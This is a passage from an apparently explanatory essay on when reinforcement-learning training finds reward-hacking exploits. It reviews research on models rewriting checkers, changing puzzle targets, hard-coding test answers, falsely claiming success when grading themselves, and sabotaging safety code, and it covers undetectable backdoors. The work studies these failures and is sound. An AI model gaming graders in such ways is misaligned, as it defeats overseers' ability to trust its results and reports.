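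When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of these models, its cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The loophole, the reward and the training method were unchanged. This is direct evidence that an exploit can be present without being reachable, at least for this model and this length of training.

The examples also influenced which cheat a model used. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the checker. A 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no examples never did this, and changed the target instead. In one puzzle it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175, and changed the target to 175. Both cheats earn the full reward, so the size of the flaw can't explain the difference.

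Seeding didn't work equally well in every model. After the same fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and below 20 per cent in two smaller models. In a separate test, larger shares of cheating examples made three small models start cheating sooner. Khalifa and colleagues report only that cheating rates were nearly zero when reinforcement learning began, so it is unclear whether the Llama model produced fewer cheats than the others or produced cheats that didn't become more common during reinforcement learning.

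Even when a model has access to an exploit, the outcome also depends on the reward used in training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with a set of demonstrations, 10 per cent of which were cheats. Training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating. Adding a reward learned from the demonstrations led to very little cheating, and the model solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward.

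### Exploits that come with good work

Ordinary training can also make a model more likely to use an exploit before the exploit is rewarded. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks that a judge scored against a list of criteria. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a response had one chosen feature, and they tested four such features: particular words, self-praise, a phrase of blessing and a special format. They tested each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of health tasks.

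Using responses from the first 60 steps, the study divided each feature's odds of appearing in good responses by its odds of appearing in poor ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
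| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both sets of tasks, the model took longer to exploit features that were less common in good work. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good responses also reinforces whatever features those responses share. Six runs are too few to establish this. The odds ratio also isn't the same as propensity, because a feature can accompany good work and still be rare. Wang and colleagues defined onset differently from Lyu and colleagues, so the step numbers in the two studies aren't comparable.

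In the other two runs, with blessings on the instruction tasks and the special format on the health tasks, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare for the model to discover in time. This fits Lyu and colleagues' results but remains a hypothesis.

A larger bonus didn't make exploitation spread faster once it had begun. On the instruction tasks, the special format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Someone who thinks of the bonus as pressure would expect a larger one to speed this up. The model produced this format only 66 per cent of the time when told to, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

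CATCH (2026), a study of programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, offers similar evidence. Lyu and colleagues report that both the model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning the reward affect when hacking emerges.

### Can training make an unsampled exploit more likely?

The best objection is that neural networks generalise. A policy rewarded for one kind of cheating may become more likely to cheat in other ways, including ways it has never sampled. The argument based on a table of separate scores does not rule this out, because all of a network's responses share weights.

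Khalifa and colleagues found evidence of such a spread. They gave ordinary programming problems, with some of the tests visible, to models trained on the number puzzle. The models cheated in a new way, by writing programs that hard-coded the answers the visible tests expected. In one model, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3 per cent before any training to 38 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning caused part of the increase in some models, but another model was still at 3 per cent after fine-tuning and reached 17 per cent after reinforcement learning on the puzzle.

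Reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour well beyond cheating on tests. Khalifa and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which studied versions of Anthropic's Claude. After learning to hack programming tasks, these models cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

Learning one exploit can also help a model find others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained in four deliberately flawed environments. In one, models graded their own answers and faced only occasional audits. They falsely claimed success by chance, were rewarded, and did so more often. Models that had learned one exploit generally carried it over to other tasks or discovered new exploits faster. The article gives no figures for the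 speedup.

These results mean that an exploit's propensity before training isn't fixed, but not that every exploit becomes reachable. Cheating on the programming problems started at 3 per cent, which is already common, and rose about 13-fold. The same increase would take a one-in-a-million exploit to about one in 77,000, so we would expect it about once in a run of 76,800 samples. Generalisation could therefore make a large difference to an exploit just out of reach but very little to one a thousand times rarer. None of these studies measured how generalisation affects exploits that rare.

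Rewarding one exploit can also make others less likely. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the winning pattern displaced the others, and the 12 main runs with exploitation had only 14 onsets of it in total. Patterns that the judge rejected generally faded. Generalisation raises the probability of behaviour that resembles what has earned rewards, whether or not that behaviour would work as an exploit. The grader can favour an exploit only after the policy produces it.

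### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers have argued over the same question about useful abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

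The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained one could.

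A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 40 per cent, pass@256 rises only to nearly 100 per cent. If training also lowers the success rate on another problem from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, pass@256 on that problem falls from 92 to 2.5 per cent. Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. If the same happens to exploits, training could make some of them too rare for the model to sample.

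Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Copying a stronger model's solutions did add new ones. Similarly, in the number puzzle, a few examples from o4-mini taught models a cheat that they hadn't found by themselves.

Part of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report that the original models assign a high average probability per token to the trained models' answers, but they checked this on only two problems, and a high average per token doesn't make the whole answer likely. If an original model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, the probability of the whole answer is about 10⁻⁷⁹. The measure also doesn't give the total probability of all the answers that use the same method, which is the quantity that matters.

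Their conclusion also depends on the number of attempts. As they point out, random typing would solve every problem with enough attempts, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what that model solves in a limited number of attempts. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much longer training would change the result. Drawing 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still solved more problems when both models had many attempts.

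*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for training that uses a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones. To see why this could work, suppose a solution needs two steps, and the policy gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. It gets both right once in a million attempts, so a run of 76,800 samples will probably never reward the full solution. If easier problems first make one step nearly certain, the policy should reach the full solution about once in a thousand attempts, or about 77 times in the run. The same would hold for an exploit if the grader rewarded partial progress towards it.

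The two positions can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning can end up far from where it started if each stage makes the next one common enough to sample. It has much more trouble when the reward comes only after a sequence of actions that the starting policy almost never takes.

### How many samples would a better method need?

GRPO only samples from its current policy, so a cleverer method might find rare responses faster. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how much faster. They study the same objective as before, reward minus β times the KL divergence, and define the coverage coefficient

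C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

over all prompts x and responses y, where π₀ is the starting policy and π* the optimal one. Informally, C is the number of responses one has to draw from the starting policy before a high-scoring one appears by chance. For the one-in-a-million exploit at β = 0.05, C is about a million.

They assume a simple kind of policy in which each response has a list of d features and its reward depends linearly on them. The learner can sample from any policy of this kind, but it finds out a response's features only by sampling it. In the hardest cases, any method that avoids having a large share of all possible responses graded needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

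C, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2)

when rewards vary by at most 1. The proof hides one high-scoring response that the starting policy almost never gives. The learner can draw about C samples until the response appears, or it can try out different policies in the hope that one of them makes it common. With many features, there are far too many policies to try.

Foster and colleagues' setting bears directly on the objection about generalisation, because the learner there generalises very well. A modest number of graded responses can reveal how reward depends on the features. Their algorithm uses this to keep the number of graded responses small, however large C is, but the number of samples it draws still grows with C. In the worst case, even a learner that knows which features score well may need many samples to find a response that has them.

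If the learner can explore one token at a time, the amount of search needed can depend on coverage per token rather than per response. This requires the extra assumption that the optimal policy can also be written token by token in the same simple form. Suppose an exploit is a string of 20 tokens, and the starting policy gives each correct token a probability of one half. The whole string has a probability of about one in a million, but a learner that can tell after each token whether it is on the right track has a far easier search, because it samples the correct next token half the time.

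The theorem describes the hardest cases for a simplified model, so it doesn't predict how long a real training run needs. It also assumes that knowledge of the grader comes only from sampling and scoring responses. A model that can read the scoring program, as o3 could in METR's test, has another source.

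## Can an exploit exist and still be too costly to find?

Suppose a bug makes a grader accept any answer that contains one secret string of 128 random bits. The exploit exists and works every time. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so an optimiser that guesses them one at a time needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, or 1.7 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses per second, this would take about 400 million times the age of the universe.

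Now suppose the grader also gives partial credit for each correct byte (8 bits), starting from the first. The optimiser tries values for the first byte until the score rises, which takes about 128 tries on average, then keeps that byte and moves on to the next. It finds all 16 bytes in about 2,000 tries, although the secret is no shorter.

| Grader gives credit for each correct block of | Average number of tries |
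|---|---|
| 1 byte | 2,000 |
| 4 bytes | 8.6 billion |
| 8 bytes | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16 bytes (the whole string) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

How hard an exploit is to find depends almost entirely on how many bits the optimiser must guess before the score rises. Extra compute makes little difference, because a thousand times as many guesses covers only about 10 more bits. The slow-cooling guarantee for simulated annealing still holds, but it is no more useful here than the guarantee that trying every string would eventually work.

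The string also has to be secret. If it appeared in a language model's training data, or in a file the model can open, the model might produce it on the first attempt.

### When almost right scores nothing

Parity functions are a standard example of a learning problem in which a partly correct solution predicts no better than guessing. Each row of d bits is labelled "odd" or "even" according to how many 1s it has in the same secret set of positions. The learner sees many random rows with their labels and must predict the labels of new rows.

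If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the learner uses only 1 and 2, its answer is right when the third bit is 0 and wrong when that bit is 1, so the learner scores 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Any wrong set of positions does equally badly, however close it is to the right one.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks that were wide enough to represent any parity function. Learning became harder as d grew, and at about d = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The paper also proves that the gradient contains almost no information about the secret. At any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across all possible secrets is at most

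G² / 2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At d = 30 there are about a billion possible secrets, so the gradient typically differs from its average by at most about G/33,000. The bound holds for any network design, so a larger network doesn't get around it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than to local minima or saddle points, so this isn't the kind of barrier that separates two peaks.

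Another of their experiments closely resembles the two graders. Each input was a set of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to work out whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. With feedback only on the final answer, training worked for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also gave feedback on the slope of each line, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps.

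The proof assumes that the secret is chosen at random, and the formal version of the failure result also assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a tiny error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 work doesn't prove that SGD can't learn parities, and shows that SGD can learn them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of d. This requires small batches and carefully constructed starting weights, which don't depend on the secret.

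Other methods don't need gradients. If the labels contain no errors, each label gives a linear equation about the secret positions, and a computer can solve a few dozen such equations almost instantly. Parity is therefore hard for ordinary gradient training but easy for a program that does algebra. An exploit that is hard to find by gradient training could likewise be easy to find by another method.

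### Progress that the score doesn't show

Gradient descent works much better when only a few positions matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained 15 kinds of network on rows of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. Every kind could learn the task within 100,000 steps, although in some settings only a fifth of the runs succeeded. In the 2017 experiment, a random secret in a row of 30 bits would typically have included about 15 positions.

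Training took roughly nᵏ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where n is the length of the row and k is the number of secret positions. For n = 30 and k = 3, nᵏ is 27,000, while 2ⁿ is about a billion. This scaling is close to the best that a broad class of algorithms can achieve. The exponent grew on longer rows, so the result doesn't mean that training can find any small set of positions in a very long input.

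In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient slightly favours the correct positions from the beginning, and training gradually amplifies this advantage long before the error falls. They also found strong evidence that the network was not searching at random. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet they saw no early successes in a million trials. The time a network took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

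A developer who watches only the score could therefore see no improvement while training moves steadily towards an exploit. This requires a gradient that contains some information, so in a policy-gradient run an exploit's reward can't produce hidden progress until the policy samples the exploit.

### Uphill all the way but too far

A search can also fail even when every step improves the score, because it may need too many steps. Computer scientists study this through a class of problems called *polynomial local search*, or PLS. In these problems, a computer can quickly score any solution and check whether a neighbouring solution is better, but reaching a local peak may still take an enormous number of steps.

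Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, applied this idea to evolution using the NK model, in which each of n genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K other genes. If K is at least 2, finding a local peak is as hard as any problem in PLS. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long.

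He also proved a broader result under the standard but unproven assumption that some problems in PLS have no polynomial-time solution. In that case, no form of evolution can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every NK landscape with K = 2, even with sexual reproduction, large mutations and random drift.

A landscape with only one peak isn't always quick to climb either. Kaznatcheev showed that on some single-peaked landscapes, a population that takes random uphill steps needs a number of steps that grows roughly as the exponential of the cube root of n. These landscapes also have a path of fewer than n steps to the peak from every starting point.

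Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. According to *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a notice from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, he argues that populations on hard landscapes never settle at a peak and that their fitness can keep growing effectively without limit. He predicts that selection weakens slowly, which is consistent with long-running evolution experiments.

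*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) constructs landscapes with both very long and very short climbs. With 121 yes-or-no variables, one uphill path has about 10.7 billion steps, but from any starting point there is also one of at most 362 steps to a peak. So even when every step raises the score, reaching a peak can still take billions of steps, depending on the route.

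If "more pressure" means always taking the largest available improvement, more pressure can make a peak harder to reach. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a class of single-peaked landscapes on which random uphill steps and simulated annealing reach the peak quickly. On some of them, a search that always takes the largest improvement needs exponentially many steps.

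These theorems are about reaching a peak, but an exploit doesn't have to be at a peak, so an optimiser may find one while it is still billions of steps away from the top. The theorems undermine the idea that training always settles, but they protect a grader only if the optimiser has to get close to a peak to find the exploit.

### Flaws that someone has hidden

Cryptography offers stronger guarantees, because it is designed to make some things impractical to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest developer could give a model a hidden flaw, or backdoor, that no efficient test would reveal. One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. People who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs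 can't tell that it has a backdoor.

For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed flaws that are undetectable even to someone who has the model's weights and training data. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, which researchers believe but haven't proved.

A model with such a flaw contains an exploit, but an optimiser without the key has no practical way to find it. So if these assumptions are true, the claim that enough pressure finds every flaw is wrong even for an optimiser with far more compute than anyone has. However, someone designed these flaws to be hard to find, whereas the flaws in an ordinary grader are usually accidents.

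### Why ordinary flaws are often cheap to find

The hardness results are about worst cases. Kaznatcheev says he chose worst-case analysis because neither data nor theory justified assuming any particular mix of landscapes. When he wrote, the largest complete fitness landscape from an experiment covered only six genes. We know even less about the typical shape of a proxy objective, so we can't use the theorems to estimate how often a real grader has an exploit that would take too long to find.

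What we know about common flaws suggests that many are easy to find. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, some judges accepted a lone "{" as the answer to a maths problem, so a single character was enough to exploit them. Other flaws can be found gradually. If a judge gives slightly higher marks to longer answers, a policy can drift into padding one sentence at a time, without a lucky guess.

The same flaw can also work on many prompts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with an AI judge, and repeated its main experiment with a random 20 per cent of the training questions. The smaller set sped up the training dynamics, including reward hacking. The paper suggests, but didn't directly test, that a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If this is right, a policy can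 learn an exploit on a small number of prompts and use it on the rest.

Ordinary flaws probably range from as easy to find as the single character to almost as hard as the secret string. An exploit that takes twenty precise actions, with no reward until the last, may be practically unreachable even if nobody hid it.

### How the limit moves with capability

A more capable model can find such an exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, earns no reward unless all ten are right, and the model gets each step right with the same probability. The table shows how often the exploit would appear in a run of 76,800 samples, the length used in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

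| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of the whole exploit | Expected appearances in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000008 |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 75 |
| 90% | 35% | 27,000 |

A steady improvement at each step takes the exploit from practically unreachable to common. The same improvement doesn't make the 128-bit string easier to find, because knowing more about programming doesn't help anyone guess random bits. Greater capability helps when an exploit has a structure that a model can learn or work out.

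Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of how exploitation changes with capability. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared each with a true reward that they kept out of training. In their main experiments, they increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

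For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. One proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars, though the designers wanted short journeys. Smaller networks merged their car from a slip road onto the motorway, slightly slowing the traffic behind. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast.

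The other sudden drops came from two more traffic proxies and one COVID proxy. The COVID proxy counted health and economic effects but left out political ones. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but would probably have been unpopular.

Four of the proxies led to no drop in true reward as the networks grew, so these experiments don't show that every flaw becomes a problem with enough scale. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks trained on it flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, but Pan and colleagues don't report that this became more common with network size.

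The sudden shifts also have more than one explanation. The small network that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted comparison in the slip-road case had only four hidden units. Very small networks may have been unable to represent the exploit at all, in which case extra size made the exploit possible rather than easier to find. The glucose example is even weaker evidence, because the larger networks did lower the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, and counted as misaligned only because the treatment cost more.

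### Do larger language models exploit more?

Recent results on language models are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the rate of reward hacking after training rose with model size, from 8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. The study also scored how well each model could judge its own solution, predict what the grader would accept and describe how to exploit the difference. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 0.10, 0.62 and 0.78. The paper describes this as a scale threshold in one environment, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise.

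*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model size had almost no effect on how much models exploited a weak AI grader. It trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against this grader on medical questions, and used a panel of stronger graders to check which criteria each answer met. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39 per cent of the criteria newly credited by the weak grader. This share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger models gave better answers by the panel's standard but were no less prone to exploit the weak grader. Even the smallest model could probably find this grader's flaws easily, so extra capability would make little difference.

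The kind of model may matter more than its size. Khalifa and colleagues, who trained models on the number puzzle, report that larger models and those specialised in coding were more vulnerable. But the three models they compared had 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show an effect of size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same study hardly cheated.

Training after the initial stage also makes a large difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave finished models tool-use tasks. Models trained mainly by extended reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3, cheated more on every kind of task than models also trained for safety and helpfulness, such as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series, which had rates near zero. Some of the models that rarely cheated were newer than those that cheated more, so weaker ability is unlikely to explain the difference. But the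 models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Cheating generally increased with task length, but the rate jumped at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The fifth and sixth steps involved hidden data or recalculating the grader's result, so the jump probably came more from new opportunities to cheat than from length.

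A model that rarely cheats may still be able to find the exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* suggests that instruction training strengthens a model's understanding of the grader while safety training partly suppresses cheating, so a model with both kinds of training might detect an exploit without using it.

Ordinary training settings also affect when reward hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) uses a simulation to predict when it will become detectable. In its tests, changing the model's size, the number of sampled responses, the learning rate or the order of the prompts, one at a time, shifted the onset, and the simulation predicted which set-ups would start hacking sooner. Even with the same grader, hacking can therefore begin during one run but only after the planned end of another.

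## What changes when training stops before it settles?

Developers usually choose in advance when a training run will stop, how large each step will be, and the order of the data. The equilibrium formula includes none of these choices because a policy that has settled doesn't depend on how it got there. If training stops before the policy settles, whether it uses an exploit can depend on which problems came first or on when the developer stopped.

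Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 0, and each training example pulls w part of the way towards a target. One example's target is 1 and the other's is −1. If each pull covers half the distance, the order 1, −1 takes w to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while the opposite order ends at 0.25, so the last example has more effect. If the first pull covers half the distance and the second only a tenth, the same two orders end at 0.35 and −0.35, so the first example has more effect.

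Real step-size schedules have a similar effect. In *SimHack*'s coding experiments, the step size rises for ten steps and then falls towards zero along half a cosine wave. It averages about half its peak, so a run of 300 steps moves the policy roughly as far as 150 steps at full size. Near the end the policy hardly changes, so a flat score there may mean only that the steps have become tiny, not that the policy has reached equilibrium.

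### Noise that doesn't behave like heat

Physicists often treat the noise from SGD's small batches as heat. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) states that this comparison requires Gaussian noise with the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and a loss with no flat directions. Under these conditions, the weights end up in a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as the energy. Real networks don't meet these conditions, because the noise varies with direction and with the weights, and the loss has many flat directions.

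In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured the noise that batches introduce when training small image classifiers. Only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the directions in which the weights could move had appreciable noise. In a network with 1,000 weights, that would be 3 to 20 directions.

Chaudhari and Soatto proved that the distribution that SGD settles into favours low values of the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise SGD minimises, on average, a different function, which depends on the network's design and the data. The network may then spend most of its time at points that aren't minima of the loss. In an example they constructed, it circles a saddle point.

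Chaudhari and Soatto's theory also predicts that the weights keep circulating after their distribution has stopped changing, just as the number of cars on each stretch of a roundabout can stay constant while they all move clockwise. This can't happen at thermal equilibrium, because molecules move between any two states equally often in each direction. To look for circulation, they trained a tiny network on images of 7 by 7 pixels for 100,000 passes through the data and ignored the first 1,000 passes. The weights' motion had slow, regular components, and their values stayed correlated over long stretches of training, whereas thermal noise would have produced random jitter.

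Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, trained five fully trained standard image networks for ten more passes through the data. The networks' performance had converged, but their weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and drifted further and further from where they were when the extra training began.

Kunin and colleagues also tracked one network's weights along two directions. The loss curved about six times as sharply in one direction as in the other. Thermal noise would spread the weights about 2.4 times as far in the flatter direction, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. The weights actually spread about equally in both. Their theory predicts this if the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply, so that the two effects cancel.

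They also found signs of rotation, but they doubt that the paths close into loops. A network rotates in many directions at once, at unrelated speeds, so its path is more likely to wander over a whole surface than to return to its starting point. Their theory treats the loss near the end of training as a simple bowl, which they call a strong simplification.

In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) worked out the exact long-run distribution for one very simple kind of network and found broken ergodicity, which means that the noise can't move the weights from some regions to others, however long training lasts. More training therefore doesn't remove the influence of the starting point.

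These experiments all used image classifiers or simplified networks, and none involved an exploit. But they do undermine one step in the argument from pressure. Even if a run could go on for ever, we couldn't tell from the loss alone where the weights would be most of the time. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise conclude that SGD needn't have a Boltzmann-type equilibrium description.

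### A gas law with a different pressure

Training can nevertheless obey something very close to the gas law. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied networks whose output stays the same if all the weights double. Their training included weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero by a small fraction at each step. Weight decay shrinks the weights, the noise pushes them outwards, and the two balance at a certain overall size. At that balance

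pV = RT

where p is the strength of the weight decay, V is half the squared length of the list of weights, T depends on the step size and the noise, and R is fixed by the number of weights.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived this for noise of equal strength in all directions, then tested it on a real image classifier with 43,692 weights. Each training run used a fixed step size and lasted a million steps, or about 2,560 passes through the images. The size of the weights closely followed the prediction except at the largest step sizes and strongest weight decay, and another relation borrowed from thermodynamics held to within about 3 per cent.

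The pressure in this law keeps the weights small and has nothing to do with pushing a system towards a higher score. In the real network, the quantity that corresponds to energy is an unknown function, not the training loss. As Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out, people rarely train networks at a fixed step size, so conditions in an ordinary run don't stay constant long enough for the law to apply.

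### How fast does an exploit spread?

In reinforcement learning, the time an exploit needs to take over can be estimated from a simple equation. Let p be the exploit's probability, and suppose that each step adds a constant amount s to the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Here s is the exploit's advantage per step. Then

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

Biologists use the same equation to describe how a gene with a constant advantage spreads through a population. Starting from p₀, the exploit reaches one half after log((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s steps, which is 13.8/s when p₀ is one in a million. With s = 0.1, it spreads as follows.

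| Step | Exploit's share of responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 46 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 92 | 1% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 184 | 99% |

If a developer stopped this run at step 92, the policy would behave well 99 per cent of the time, but the exploit would already be 10,000 times as common as at the start. After another 46 steps, it would make up half of all responses.

Gas leaking through a fixed hole follows a different equation. If q is the share of the gas that has escaped, then

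dq/dt = k(1 − q)

where k depends on the hole. The exploit's equation has an extra factor of p, because rewarded exploits lead to more exploits. The leak is therefore fastest at the very beginning, while an exploit spreads slowly at first and fastest when it has reached one half. A better physical comparison is water flowing over an earth dam, which cuts its channel deeper as it goes.

In the equation, probability grows smoothly, but a policy learns from discrete samples. In the table, the exploit becomes 100 times as common in the first 46 steps. Even at those growing probabilities, a run with 256 samples per step would draw 0.25 exploits on average in that time, and most runs would draw none. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million until the policy first samples it, the average wait is about 3,900 steps, or 28 times as long as the whole climb to a probability of one half.

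Growth after the first sample may also be slower than the equation suggests. In a policy with a separate score for each response, the average push towards an exploit is proportional to p. For a plain policy-gradient step with just two possible responses, this gives

dp/dt = c p²(1 − p)²

with c a constant. Getting from 1 per cent to one half now takes about 108/c steps, and getting there from one in a million takes about 1,000,000/c. With a constant advantage, the rarer exploit needed only three times as long. Here it needs more than 9,000 times as long.

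Lyu and colleagues found that onset came roughly twice as late at half the exposure, which seems to fit the second equation better. With a constant advantage, halving the starting probability would add only about 0.7/s steps. The comparison is imperfect because exposure also includes how often the judge accepts the exploit, and that rate would change s. Neither equation allows for generalisation from similar behaviour that has earned rewards.

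### The same loophole in 325 runs

*SimHack*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, reports the largest set of measurements on the timing of exploits. They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model and 33 recipes. A recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the step size. The runs produced over 19 million responses and took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

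Each run had one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would check the model's program, but didn't include the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader would run that. In the second, the prompt included some example tests, and a program that only listed the right answers to those examples earned full reward. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses use the loophole.

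In *SimHack*, a policy that cheated more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicted which exploit would win, but they mostly compared patterns competing within one run, with the same model, problems and settings. *SimHack* compares runs in which these differed. The starting rate evidently matters, but it isn't enough to forecast the timing of onset across recipes.

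The same thing happened with two kinds of cheating on the example tests. Early on, most programs that passed only the examples were wrong solutions that happened to fit them. Programs with the answers written into them were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned 3, 6 and 580986 for the three examples and 0 for every other input.

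Chance also had a large effect. For each of eight recipes, the researchers made ten runs that differed only in their random numbers. They used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, and were off by 23.5 per cent on average. A run can therefore reach onset well before another with the same grader, model, data and settings. The prediction was exactly right for the recipe with a smaller step size, probably because those runs ended before cheating became dominant, in which case the study records the final step as the onset.

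Sampling more responses per problem could make onset earlier, as one would expect if the policy must first find the exploit by chance. However, the study measures time in steps, and a step with 64 responses per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16. An onset that is earlier in steps therefore may not be earlier in samples.

For each problem, the simulator keeps only the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else. At each step it draws some outcomes, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities, including those of problems that weren't in the batch. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger one. Its error in the median onset was 11.3 per cent, about half that of the prediction from five real runs.

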